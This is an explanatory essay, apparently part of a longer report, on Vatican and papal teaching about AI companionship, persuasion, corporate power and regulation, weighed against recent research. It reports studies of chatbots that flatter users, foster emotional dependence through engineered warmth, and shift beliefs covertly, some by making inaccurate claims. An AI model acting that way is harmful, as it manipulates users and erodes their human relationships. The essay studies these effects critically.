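He also had an objection that a notice could not resolve. He told Allen that human life makes sense because of "human beings and encounter, being with one another", and that people discover the presence of God in those relationships. A visitor to the website might get a correct answer to a question about baptism, but would not have met the pope. This objection applies to any avatar offered as a substitute for meeting a person. It does not obviously apply to one that reads out museum labels, and Leo's phrase "high on the list" allows for such uses.

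## Simulated friendship and affectionate chatbots

Leo XIV turned down a proposal for a virtual pope partly because its visitors would not have met a real person. The same objection is the basis for the best-known warning in his January message, which is about chatbots that imitate friendship. The Vatican had already taught much of what he wrote there, but his account of how this imitation affects people was new.

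### What Leo added

The main predecessor of Leo's warning is the Vatican's Note, which discusses human relationships in paragraphs 56 to 63. In 2024, Francis wrote one general sentence about simulation that distorts relationships, but he had deepfakes in mind and did not mention people who talk to a chatbot for company.

The dicasteries start from the Second Vatican Council's teaching that people cannot live or develop their gifts without relationships with others. They say AI cannot provide such relationships because it has no empathy. They write that emotions express how a whole person, body included, relates to the world, and so are more than facial expressions or phrases produced in response to prompts. Empathy means listening, welcoming what is different in someone else, and understanding even that person's silences.

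In these paragraphs, the dicasteries mainly criticize anthropomorphism, which means treating or presenting a machine as if it had human thoughts or feelings. They say that people should never misrepresent AI as a person and that doing so for fraud is "a grave ethical violation". They worry that children who grow up with chatbots will treat other people in the same transactional way and see teachers as mere dispensers of information. Some people, they note, already look to AI for companionship or emotional bonds. They warn that anyone who replaces God and other people with technology may end up with "a lifeless image", and they cite Bible verses about idols, including the golden calf.

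*Antiqua et Nova* had already argued that machines only simulate relationships, and it discussed lonely people who turn to AI for companionship. Leo XIV was more concerned with how chatbots affect the people who use them. He added that their constant availability, excessive affection and adaptation to each user together shape people's emotional states without their noticing.

Leo also attributed anthropomorphism to AI systems themselves, writing of their "anthropomorphizing tendencies." The dicasteries had blamed the language of AI practitioners, which more careful wording could correct. But careful wording in engineers' papers makes no difference when a chatbot tells a user that it missed her.

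Leo's January message omits some of the Note's teaching. He does not explain why machines lack empathy, and he mentions "the most vulnerable" but not children specifically. He also leaves out the dicasteries' point that AI can do good when it helps people form genuine connections with one another. Instead of the image of the idol, he uses a "world of mirrors" in which people make everything "in our image and likeness". The phrase reverses the Genesis verse in which God makes human beings in his own image.

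Leo changed the emphasis again in paragraph 100 of *Magnifica humanitas*. In January he had conceded only that anthropomorphism can be entertaining. In May he granted that talking to a chatbot is "at times genuinely helpful", but he now saw the main danger as the risk that people may lose "the very desire to form genuine human connections". Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) summarised this as a warning about vulnerable users who mistake artificial empathy for real connection, which is closer to the Note and the January message than to the encyclical's main point. The difference matters in practice because an on-screen notice can correct a false belief but cannot restore a lost desire for human connection.

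### Why a mirror cannot be a friend

Leo begins his argument in January by claiming that other people are "always different from ourselves" and that nobody can have relationships or friendships without embracing them. Even two friends who agree about everything are different people, and either of them can be tired, refuse a favour or say something unwelcome. Leo's argument requires only this kind of difference, so it is compatible with Aristotle's view that a friend is another self and that the best friends are alike in virtue. The Vatican's Note requires the same difference, because it describes empathy as entering into another person's experience while "maintaining the distinction between self and other".

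The second premise, that a chatbot only mirrors its user, oversimplifies the technology. A language model has learned from the writing of a vast number of people, so it can offer a user opinions she has never encountered, and its developers can train it to tell her when she is wrong. If Leo means that chatbots agree with people too much, developers could fix the problem. If he means that nobody is there to disagree, no change in design would help, and the premise depends on the Vatican's view that a machine is not a person. His argument works only with the second meaning, though his image of mirrors suggests the first.

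Good evidence also supports the first meaning. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants on AI that habitually affirms its users' views. Most participants who could choose between response styles preferred the sycophantic one. They did not think its advice was better, but it made them feel most understood. Developers could build a companion that argues more, but many users would choose one that affirms their views.

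Leo's third premise is that technology can exploit people's need for relationships. A company that sells subscriptions has an obvious motive to do this, but a chatbot could also become too affectionate without anyone planning it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, point out that developers typically train models on people's reactions to single, short conversations, where warmth appeals most. They scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for behaviour such as simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, and found that scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

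Leo concludes from these premises that replacing people with chatbots harms both the person who does it and society. The harm to the person follows fairly directly, since someone who avoids others gets no practice in dealing with them. Leo says much less about how it harms "the social, cultural and political fabric of society". Perhaps he thinks people learn to live with difficult fellow citizens by having difficult friends. That would fit his complaint about social media groups in which everyone agrees, but he does not connect the two himself.

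Leo's conclusion is also conditional, because he writes that the damage occurs "when we substitute" AI systems for relationships with others. It doesn't apply to someone who talks to a chatbot and still has dinner with her friends.

### Comfort, honesty and practice

A housebound widower whose friends have died may have no human company for a chatbot to replace, and one that asks about his day could be a real comfort to him. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), AI companions have relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to a task-based assistant.

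Leo's January message has no answer to this case, but his concession in the encyclical covers it. The Note offers another reply by calling on people to console those in sorrow and identify with the poor and suffering. Here, that advice applies to the widower's neighbours and family, who might visit less often once he has a machine to talk to. It is good advice for them, but it doesn't help him when nobody visits.

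It is also unclear how much the chatbot would help him in the long run. According to *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), companions can relieve loneliness in the moment, but heavy and emotionally dependent use can displace human contact and make loneliness worse. This risk is greatest for people who already lack human support, so the people with the best reason to use a companion may also be the most at risk. For older people, the evidence is too limited to settle the question. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, a meta-analysis, pooled three randomised trials with 190 participants and found no significant reduction in loneliness. The margin of error included both a very large benefit and serious harm.

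Another objection is that many users know they are talking to a machine. Leo calls the imitation of feeling "deceptive", but a reader who cries over a novel has not been fooled, and users of companion chatbots may be enjoying a similar fiction. This objection is good against the January message but weaker against the encyclical, because people can become attached to a chatbot without believing anything false about it.

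In the main trial by Kirk and colleagues, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make it warmer or colder, and randomly assigned participants to the versions. On average, participants continued to see the model as more of a tool than a friend. But those with warmer versions felt six points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and were about six points keener to seek AI companionship in future. At the end of the trial, 44% of all participants chose to say goodbye to the model, although this took extra time.

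The warmer versions also moved people about 14 points towards seeing the model as a friend and about five points towards believing that AI is conscious. Knowing at the start that a chatbot is a machine may therefore protect people less than the comparison with a novel suggests.

Shy people might also use a chatbot to practise difficult conversations. Someone who rehearses with a machine before talking to her sister has used the technology to reach another person, which the dicasteries explicitly welcome in the Note. But it is hard to tell whether the practice works. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Those who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to report that it had helped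 their relationships with family and friends. However, a separate measure of their social health showed no such link, so the gains may have been mostly in how they felt about the experience.

The same trial is relevant to the encyclical's warning that people will lose the desire for human company. Replika users wanted social contact more than the word-game players did after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two, but by the end of the third week there was no significant difference. Participants answered questions about whether they wanted company, support or someone to talk to "right now". The Replika users' higher scores, which seem to count against Leo, could therefore reflect either a healthy appetite for company or an unmet need for it.

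### Whether chatbots harm wellbeing and relationships

The randomised trials give little support to the claim that a few weeks with a companion chatbot makes people worse off. Guingrich and Graziano found no significant effect on loneliness or social health. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible difference in emotional or social health between people who used warm and cold versions. They did find that people who discussed personal matters with the AI had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 of a standard deviation.

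Kirk and colleagues instead found that participants became attached to the AI without benefiting from it. Participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only four points more by the twentieth, while their sadness at parting grew. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, and the researchers estimated that warmth produced one additional case of this for every 23 people exposed to it. These findings support Leo's claim that chatbots can exploit a need for relationships, though they do not show that users were harmed within a month.

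The trial also complicates Leo's phrase "excessively affectionate". People became most attached to moderately warm versions of the chatbot, and the warmest version put them off. A moderately warm chatbot may therefore be more of a danger than a very warm one. The phrase is still defensible if "excessively" means more than is good for the user, but people who watch for obvious excess will miss the design that creates the most attachment.

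UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment in which 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by around nine percent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot worked no better than the journal. Fortune (2026) quotes the psychologist Nicholas Epley, who thinks conversations with chatbots lack the "sense of being known by another person".

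That is very close to Leo's first premise, but the comparison may have put the chatbot at a disadvantage. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* mentions what is apparently the same experiment and notes that the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier sessions. A fellow student can also introduce someone to other friends. Even if a chatbot does no good, that does not show that it does harm.

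Heavy use looks worse, though cause and effect are hard to separate. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who spent more time on it ended up lonelier and socialised less, even after the researchers allowed for their starting levels. But the researchers randomised the kind of conversation and whether it was by text or voice, not the amount of use, and they had no group without a chatbot. People who were becoming lonelier may have talked to it more.

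*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the same difficulty, though it followed users for longer. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented personas, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use was associated with lower wellbeing, mainly through less time with other people in person, as Leo would expect. The associations were small, however, and someone whose friendships are already failing has more reason to keep using a companion.

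A trial that took AI away from people gives better evidence that it displaces human contact. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks, and blocked more than thirty AI services to enforce it. People who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 of a standard deviation, and met more people face to face. They were still less lonely two weeks after the break ended. Their general wellbeing did not improve measurably. The trial included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the result may not hold for those most attached to it.

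Few of these participants were using ChatGPT as a friend. About 84% used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. During the break, some asked friends, relatives and colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to the AI. Leo's message links the loss of human contact to chatbots' affection and imitation, but this trial suggests that constant availability may be enough, because people can ask a chatbot, rather than a neighbour, for practical help without mistaking it for a person.

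The encyclical's concern about desire is best supported by a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, which used a representative American sample. People who talked to sycophantic AI became less satisfied with their real social interactions, and nearly as likely to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. Lower satisfaction is not the same as a loss of desire, and the cause was flattery rather than companionship itself. Still, people who find their friends disappointing compared with AI have some reason to see them less.

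Leo wrote that this technology "can lead" to painful consequences, and the evidence supports a claim of that strength. According to the review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, researchers have documented dependency-like use and displacement in some groups but have not yet measured how much of each problem chatbots cause across the population. The randomised trials lasted only about two to four weeks, so they cannot show how confiding in a chatbot for ten years affects someone.

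### Persuasion and personalisation

Leo XIV also wrote that chatbots are "surprisingly effective at covert persuasion" because they continually adapt their interactions to each person.

Leo's first claim is correct. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate online against either a human or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents also received basic personal details about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. Excluding ties, GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than human opponents 64% of the time. Without them it had no clear advantage, which also supports Leo's third claim.

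A much larger study suggests that personalisation matters less. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it to use a particular strategy made it up to 27% more persuasive, while tailoring its arguments to the individual added much less. The most persuasive models worked mainly by filling the conversation with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. Given its size and range, this study deserves more weight than the debate experiment, so Leo was probably wrong to attribute chatbots' persuasiveness to personalisation.

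Users may nevertheless feel that a chatbot knows them. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a model that could draw on their earlier conversations. People noticed its memory, but this had mostly no effect on how engaging or likeable they found it. Warmth made the model seem more personalised, even to participants whose version had no memory of earlier conversations. This suggests that a warm tone can make people feel they are receiving personal attention. Kirk and colleagues did not test persuasion, so their study does not show that warmth changes political opinions.

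The claim that the influence is "covert" is the hardest to test. A debate is an open attempt to change someone's mind, and neither persuasion study examined a companion that a user had trusted for months. The nearest evidence is the change in beliefs about AI consciousness in Kirk and colleagues' trial. Participants had signed up to talk about their own lives or British politics, but those given warmer versions became more inclined to think that AI has feelings. A single conversation had no such effect. This is the kind of gradual, unnoticed influence Leo describes, though the beliefs that changed were about AI itself and the change didn't serve anyone's campaign.

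If chatbots persuade mostly by making many claims, some of them false, then Leo's advice to check the sources that AI provides is a good defence. That advice would help much less against a companion chatbot that changed people's views by being kind to them, because there would be no claim to check.

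## The power of companies, responsibility and regulation

Users can check the sources a chatbot gives them, but they have no say in how a company trains it or makes money from it. Francis, the two dicasteries and Leo XIV therefore asked companies and governments to act, as well as users. They differed more over how far to rely on law than over who is responsible.

### From a treaty to a list of duties

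In the last section of his peace message, Francis urged all nations to adopt a binding treaty on the development and use of AI. He reasoned that because AI crosses borders, states that regulate it at home also need international organisations to broker agreements and help enforce them. He wanted regulation to encourage good practice as well as prevent harm, and the poor and powerless to have a voice in the debate about it.

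Earlier in the peace message, Francis wrote that it is not enough to presume that designers will act ethically, and he asked for bodies to examine ethical problems and protect the rights of people affected by AI. Where AI manipulates people's choices, he wanted its producers, its deployers and government authorities to bear "a clear legal responsibility". A few weeks later, in the 2024 message, he repeated the treaty appeal word for word but added that regulation alone is not enough.

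Francis put many of his other demands in the 2024 message as questions, without specifying who should meet them. In one, he asked how to make businesses that develop platforms accept responsibility for content and advertising as newspaper editors do. That would be a large legal change in countries such as the United States, where the law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post. He also asked how to make platforms interoperable, meaning that people on one can communicate with people on another. Users could then leave a dominant platform without losing their contacts.

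The dicasteries wrote more systematically about responsibility in paragraphs 39 to 48 of the Vatican's Note. They reasoned that since only human beings are moral agents, a person has to answer for whatever a machine does. But it can be hard to find out who, because even developers may not understand how a neural network reached its result, and the harm may appear only years later. The dicasteries therefore called for accountability "at each stage of the decision-making process", with ultimate responsibility resting with the people who make the decisions.

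Suppose a hospital program that ranks emergency patients repeatedly ranks women with heart attacks too low. Under the Note's approach, the developer is responsible for the training data, the hospital for buying the program without testing it, and the doctor for following it despite the evidence in front of her. This is sensible, but each of them can blame the other two. The dicasteries ask for regulation that keeps "all legal entities" accountable, but they don't explain how a court should divide the damages.

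They also invoke subsidiarity, which favors smaller communities but lets a higher authority act where lower ones can't. No family or parish can inspect a model that a company trained on another continent, so the principle isn't a reason to leave out the treaty Francis called for. Francis had also left states responsible for regulating AI within their borders, which is consistent with subsidiarity.

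In January 2026, Leo XIV turned some of Francis's questions into demands. Francis had asked how to make clear whether an image shows an event or simulates one, and Leo told media companies to label AI content. But he was gentler than Francis with the platforms. He asked the people who run them to look after the common good as they would their own children, and did not bring up editors' liability. He "invited" developers to be transparent. A company that ignored either request would face no penalty unless legislators, whom Leo addressed next, imposed one.

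Leo did not repeat Francis's appeal for a treaty, possibly because a binding one already existed. In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature. The Holy See had taken part in the negotiations. The convention is much weaker than what Francis wanted, since it leaves out national defence and gives each state considerable freedom over how to deal with private companies. Leo may also have thought that readers of a message about the media could do little about a treaty, although Francis had made his appeal to the same readers. In July 2026, however, the Holy See was again stressing international cooperation on AI, according to The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV urges international dialogue during "epochal turning point" in AI*.

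### A handful of companies

Leo described the industry's structure as "oligopolistic control". In economics, an oligopoly is a market that a few sellers dominate. Leo worried about these companies' influence over behaviour and over the record of the past, rather than the high prices that usually concern economists.

The dicasteries treated the political and economic dangers separately. In paragraph 53 of the Note, they wrote that no individual can oversee the huge datasets behind AI, so accountability is poor and a company could use its systems to steer public opinion in its own interest. In paragraph 64, they feared that a few large corporations would keep the value AI creates, leaving little for the businesses that use it. Leo's January message addresses only the political danger. He returned to the economic danger in August 2026, when he told Catholic legislators that algorithms are creating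 a new form of domination and that AI could become a tool of "economic colonialism" (Gioino, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*).

Francis attributed the concentration of power partly to what he called the technocratic paradigm, the habit of letting efficiency, control and profit decide how to treat people and nature. In the peace message, he wrote that under this paradigm knowledge and wealth could "accumulate in the hands of a few". He recommended a "sense of limit", because people who try to overcome every limit through technology risk losing control over themselves. *Antiqua et Nova* adopted the term "technocratic paradigm" in paragraph 54. Leo did not use it in his January message, but he similarly criticized platforms that pursue only profit.

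The oligopoly Leo criticizes is a different problem from the technocratic paradigm, and a remedy for one may not help with the other. A government could break up the largest companies and leave twenty smaller ones that all measure success by how long users stay. Competition might then make chatbots more affectionate and feeds more addictive, because each company would fear losing users to rivals. Competition would help more with Leo's other worry, that a few companies could rewrite history, because readers could compare several accounts of the same event.

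The number also depends on what one counts. Few organisations can afford to train the most capable models, but anyone with suitable hardware can download some good models and run them without asking the developer. Leo is right that a few companies make the leading systems, but he overstates the case if he means that they also control everything people do with AI.

### Whether a tool can be neutral

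Francis wrote in the peace message that technological innovations are not "neutral", citing his encyclical *Laudato si'*. He said the same of algorithms in the 2024 message, and the Note says it of all scientific and technical activity in paragraph 36.

In its weak form, the claim is that people make technology for reasons and under the influence of their culture. Few people would disagree, but this settles little, because a kitchen knife is also made for a reason and both a cook and a murderer can use it. The strong form is that a design can favour certain uses or wrong certain people, whoever is using it. Francis needed the strong form when he wrote that algorithms replicate the injustices of the environments they come from.

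He mentioned asylum among the decisions that AI might soon make. Suppose an asylum office buys a program that scores how credible applicants are, and the program counts missing papers against them. People who fled in a hurry often have no papers. An honest official who uses the program as its makers intended will turn away people with good claims. Leo describes this kind of fault in paragraph 104 of *Magnifica humanitas*, where he writes that a system can carry wrong criteria in its design.

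This need not conflict with calling AI a tool, as Leo did in January. People who say that something is "only a tool" usually mean that everything depends on the user, but the dicasteries called AI "a tool, not a person" in a paragraph about telling machines from human beings. In that context, calling AI a tool means that it is not a person and leaves open whether it is well made. A faulty tool can spoil a careful user's work, as a ruler with the wrong markings would for a carpenter.

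A year before the encyclical, the Note had nearly settled whether technology is neutral. Paragraph 40 comes close to saying that it is, since it states that people can direct AI towards good or bad ends and that its moral evaluation has to consider how they use it. Paragraph 41 adds that the means matter too, as does the "overall vision" of the human person built into a system, and paragraph 42 requires an evaluation of all of these. A system designed around a wrong criterion would fail that evaluation even if people used it for good ends. Paragraph 104 of the encyclical therefore makes the point more directly and with greater authority, but adds little that is new.

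Paragraph 41 still leaves a gap, because the dicasteries trace what is built into technology to the worldview of its developers, owners, users and regulators, but a model can learn a criterion that none of these people hold. The asylum program might have learned from thousands of old decisions that applicants from one region usually fail, and begun to mark them down for it. Examining its developers' beliefs would not reveal this. To detect it, someone would have to run the program on pairs of applicants who differ only in where they come from. Leo's January message covers this case better, because he mentions prejudices in the data as well as the builders' views.

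Who should answer for a fault also depends on where it lies. In paragraph 46, the dicasteries hold users "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated" to a machine. That is fair to an official who could have checked the score and didn't, but hard on one who couldn't see the criterion. In that case, most of the blame should go to those who built the program and those who bought it. AI literacy, which Leo relied on so much in January, would not have helped that official much either.

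### "Disarming" AI and choosing its values

In paragraphs 95 to 111 and 142 of the encyclical, Leo asks for more than he did in January. He wants the world to "disarm" AI and treat data as a shared good. He supports age limits and thinks societies should sometimes adopt AI more slowly. *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, a report published by the United States bishops' conference (USCCB), describes the call as addressed to governments, technology leaders and society at large.

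Francis and Leo had both spoken of disarming communication, and in the encyclical Leo applied the word to AI. According to Mission Societies' *Pope Leo Issues 'Magnifica humanitas' Urging the Disarmament of AI*, he explained at the presentation that he had heard "very troubling voices" about autonomous weapons, and about algorithms that can deny people health care, employment or security based on prejudiced data. He admitted that the phrase was forceful, but said the present moment needs words capable of "awakening consciences".

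His two examples call for different measures. States can disarm in the ordinary sense by giving up autonomous weapons and checking that others do the same. Disarming an algorithm that refuses someone medical treatment presumably means taking away its power to decide alone, for instance by giving patients a right to have a doctor review the refusal. Using "disarm" for both makes a good headline but gives legislators poor guidance. Engineers who work on neither may also think he is accusing them.

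Treating data as a shared good has a similar difficulty. A single patient's scan is worth little to a company, but a million scans can train a valuable model, so it seems unfair for whoever collects them to keep all the proceeds. A government might put the records in a public trust, charge companies for access, or make a dominant company share with its rivals. Wider access would weaken the oligopoly, but it would put patients' privacy at some risk, and Leo wants to protect that too. Letting approved researchers use the records without taking copies might satisfy both aims.

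Alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the values or intentions that people want them to have, is central to what AI companies say about safety. Leo doubts that aligning AI with human values is enough if a few people choose the values. If engineers succeeded completely, a system would do exactly what its makers intend, giving them a far more dependable instrument. That would be good only if their intentions were good, so success at alignment would make it more important who chooses the values.

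Leo doubts whether alignment is sufficient, but he can accept that it is necessary. He could therefore agree with a researcher in the field who replied, correctly, that a system nobody can control is worse for everyone, and that no parliament can govern a machine that does not follow instructions.

Companies have tried to give more people a say in the values their models follow. Anthropic trained its models on a list of principles it called a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (2023) explains that some of them came from the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The same year, Anthropic asked about a thousand Americans to help draft an alternative list and trained an experimental model on the result. But the company still decides whom to ask and whether to use the answers.

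Letting the public choose an AI's values would not fully satisfy the Church either. Catholics believe that human dignity is a truth about people that no majority can vote away. In a country where most people favour assisted suicide, a chatbot with democratically chosen values might help a patient arrange it, and Leo would object as strongly as if a company had chosen the values. He objects to a few people making the choice, but he also believes that some values are right whoever chooses them, and he would have to persuade the public of this as well as companies.

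### What the law requires of chatbots and labels

Leo's two most specific requests in January were for regulation that protects people from becoming emotionally attached to chatbots and for clear labels on AI content. Legislators had already started working on both.

California's Senate Bill 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, three weeks before the message. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines partly by their ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must state clearly that it is artificial. Operators must also have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know are minors to take a break and tell them that the chatbot is not human. People injured by a violation can sue for damages. New York's law on AI companions,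 in Article 47 of its General Business Law, has applied since November 2025 and requires similar notices for users of every age.

These laws address deception and emergencies more than attachment. The trials of warm and cold chatbots suggest that people can grow attached to a system they know is a machine, so a reminder every three hours may do little. An earlier version of the California bill came closer to what Leo wants. It would have required operators to take reasonable steps to avoid rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, but legislators removed that provision before passing the bill.

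Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 went further still. They would forbid providers of humanlike AI services from designing them to replace social interaction or induce dependence, and would require providers to intervene when users show signs of addiction. This is close to what Leo asked for, but a company can detect emotional dependence only by watching its users' emotions closely, and Leo had complained in the same message about systems that catalogue people's thoughts.

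It is not obvious that the law should keep adults from becoming attached to chatbots. Adults become attached to many things that cannot return their affection, and lawmakers writing a ban would have to decide which feelings are excessive. The age limits Leo supports in the encyclical are easier to defend, since most countries already restrict what companies may sell to children.

Labelling law is more developed. Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, providers of systems that generate synthetic sound, pictures, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect it. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, with lighter duties for evidently artistic or satirical work. The Act as adopted applies these duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market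 until February 2027 to add the detectable marks. China has required visible and hidden labels since September 2025.

The European rules are weakest on labelling, the point on which Leo was firmest. He wanted media companies to mark everything that AI generates or manipulates. The Act requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, but exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. A newspaper can therefore print an AI-written article without a label if an editor has read it through. The exemption has a reasonable basis, since readers can hold the editor to account for errors, but under Leo's standard they would also know whether a person wrote the article.

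### A brake on progress, or too vague to apply

Some technologists object to any policy that slows AI down. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which predates the Vatican texts on AI discussed here, the investor Marc Andreessen claimed that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". If AI can find a cure for a disease, then delaying AI causes deaths that the cure would have prevented. These deaths are easy to overlook because nobody knows whom the cure would have saved.

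Francis's definition of progress gives this objection some force. In the peace message, he wrote that developments which fail to improve life for all humanity and instead worsen inequality "can never count as true progress". A new vaccine usually reaches rich countries first and so widens the gap in health for some years. It would be strange to deny that the vaccine is progress, and Francis probably did not mean to, since he gave thanks in the same message for the ills that science has remedied. His sentence works as a test of a technology's eventual effects, but would rule out too much if applied to the first few years.

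Leo answered in January that the task is to guide innovation, not stop it, but this doesn't address Andreessen's point, because guidance takes time too. The encyclical's acceptance of slower adoption "at times" is a better answer. Delaying a cancer-detection program by a year could cause many deaths, while the same delay to a companion chatbot for ten-year-olds would cause very few and would give researchers time to study its effects on children. Andreessen's argument assumes that AI's main effect is to save lives, which isn't true of much of what companies sell.

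Lawmakers and engineers could make the opposite complaint, that the appeals are too general to act on. Francis offered human dignity as one of the "indisputable criteria" for judging technologies before anyone uses them. If a company says its tool for monitoring employees respects their dignity by keeping them safe, and a trade union says the tool violates it by spying on them, a regulator cannot use the criterion to decide which of them is right.

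A Catholic technology executive takes the other side in The Catholic Herald's *Tech leaders should take Pope Leo XIV's AI encyclical seriously*, urging AI companies to treat the pope's reflections as a practical guide and not a theological curiosity. Generality can also be defended on principle. In *Gaudium et spes*, its constitution on the Church in the modern world, the Second Vatican Council warned lay Catholics not to expect their pastors to have a concrete solution to every problem. On this view, popes supply the principles and people who know the technology write the rules. Leo's requests for labels and age limits, unlike "disarming" AI, are specific enough for a legislator to draft into law and for a reader to check whether the law meets them.

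*Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical* (McLellan, 2026) reports that by August both men had endorsed the encyclical and it was gaining support among technology leaders and policymakers. Leo may have persuaded them, but people can endorse a general principle without giving anything up. A better test of industry support would be whether companies that praise the encyclical accept a rule that loses them money.

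### Anthropic at the presentation

The presentation of the encyclical raised a different worry, that the Vatican is too close to the companies it criticises. Fortune (2026) called Christopher Olah, who sat beside the pope, a "curious speaker" because he is a self-declared atheist and a billionaire co-founder of Anthropic, one of the world's most valuable AI companies. The photograph accompanying McLellan (2026) shows Leo shaking Olah's hand. Such a picture is valuable to Anthropic, which has announced a funding round that valued it at $965 billion and has filed confidentially for a stock market listing. A company that appears next to the pope as a partner in moral reflection may find it easier to persuade customers and regulators that it needs less supervision.

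In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, Olah (2026) argued partly for more supervision. He said every leading AI laboratory, including his own, works under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing", and he named commercial and geopolitical pressure, pride and ambition. He concluded that the world needs critics outside those incentives who will tell the laboratories when they are failing. The Next Web reported in *From the Vatican stage, Anthropic’s Chris Olah says AI cannot be steered* that no leader of a major AI company had made this argument on a platform of that scale before.

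This was a real concession, and it supports Leo's doubt about leaving values to a few, but it did not commit Anthropic to anything. Olah asked for "informed critics" and "moral voices", who can embarrass a company, but not for a regulator with the power to stop it.

The technology ethicist Brian Patrick Green defended the choice of Olah as speaker. He told the *National Catholic Reporter*, as quoted in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Why is AI Company Anthropic Helping Launch Pope Leo XIV's Encyclical?*, that of everyone in the industry the Vatican could have chosen, Olah is "probably the right person". The timing also supports the choice, because Leo had signed the encyclical ten days before the presentation, so nothing Olah said there could have softened it. The finished text directly challenges the few who decide what AI should value. However, engineers had taken part in the earlier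 consultations, and influence at that stage is much harder for outsiders to see. Publishing who was consulted and what they asked for would be a sensible precaution whenever the Vatican writes about an industry.

At the encyclical's launch in the Vatican, Olah also treated the nature of AI models as an open question, though the dicasteries had closed it. He said his team keeps finding structures inside the models that mirror results from neuroscience, and internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". He said he did not know what this means and asked the Church to help discern the nature of these systems. The Note already teaches that AI is a tool and not a person, and in January Leo had described the models' empathy and friendship as simulation. Olah's findings do not contradict those of the dicasteries, because he was careful to write "functionally",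 the word they use for what AI does.
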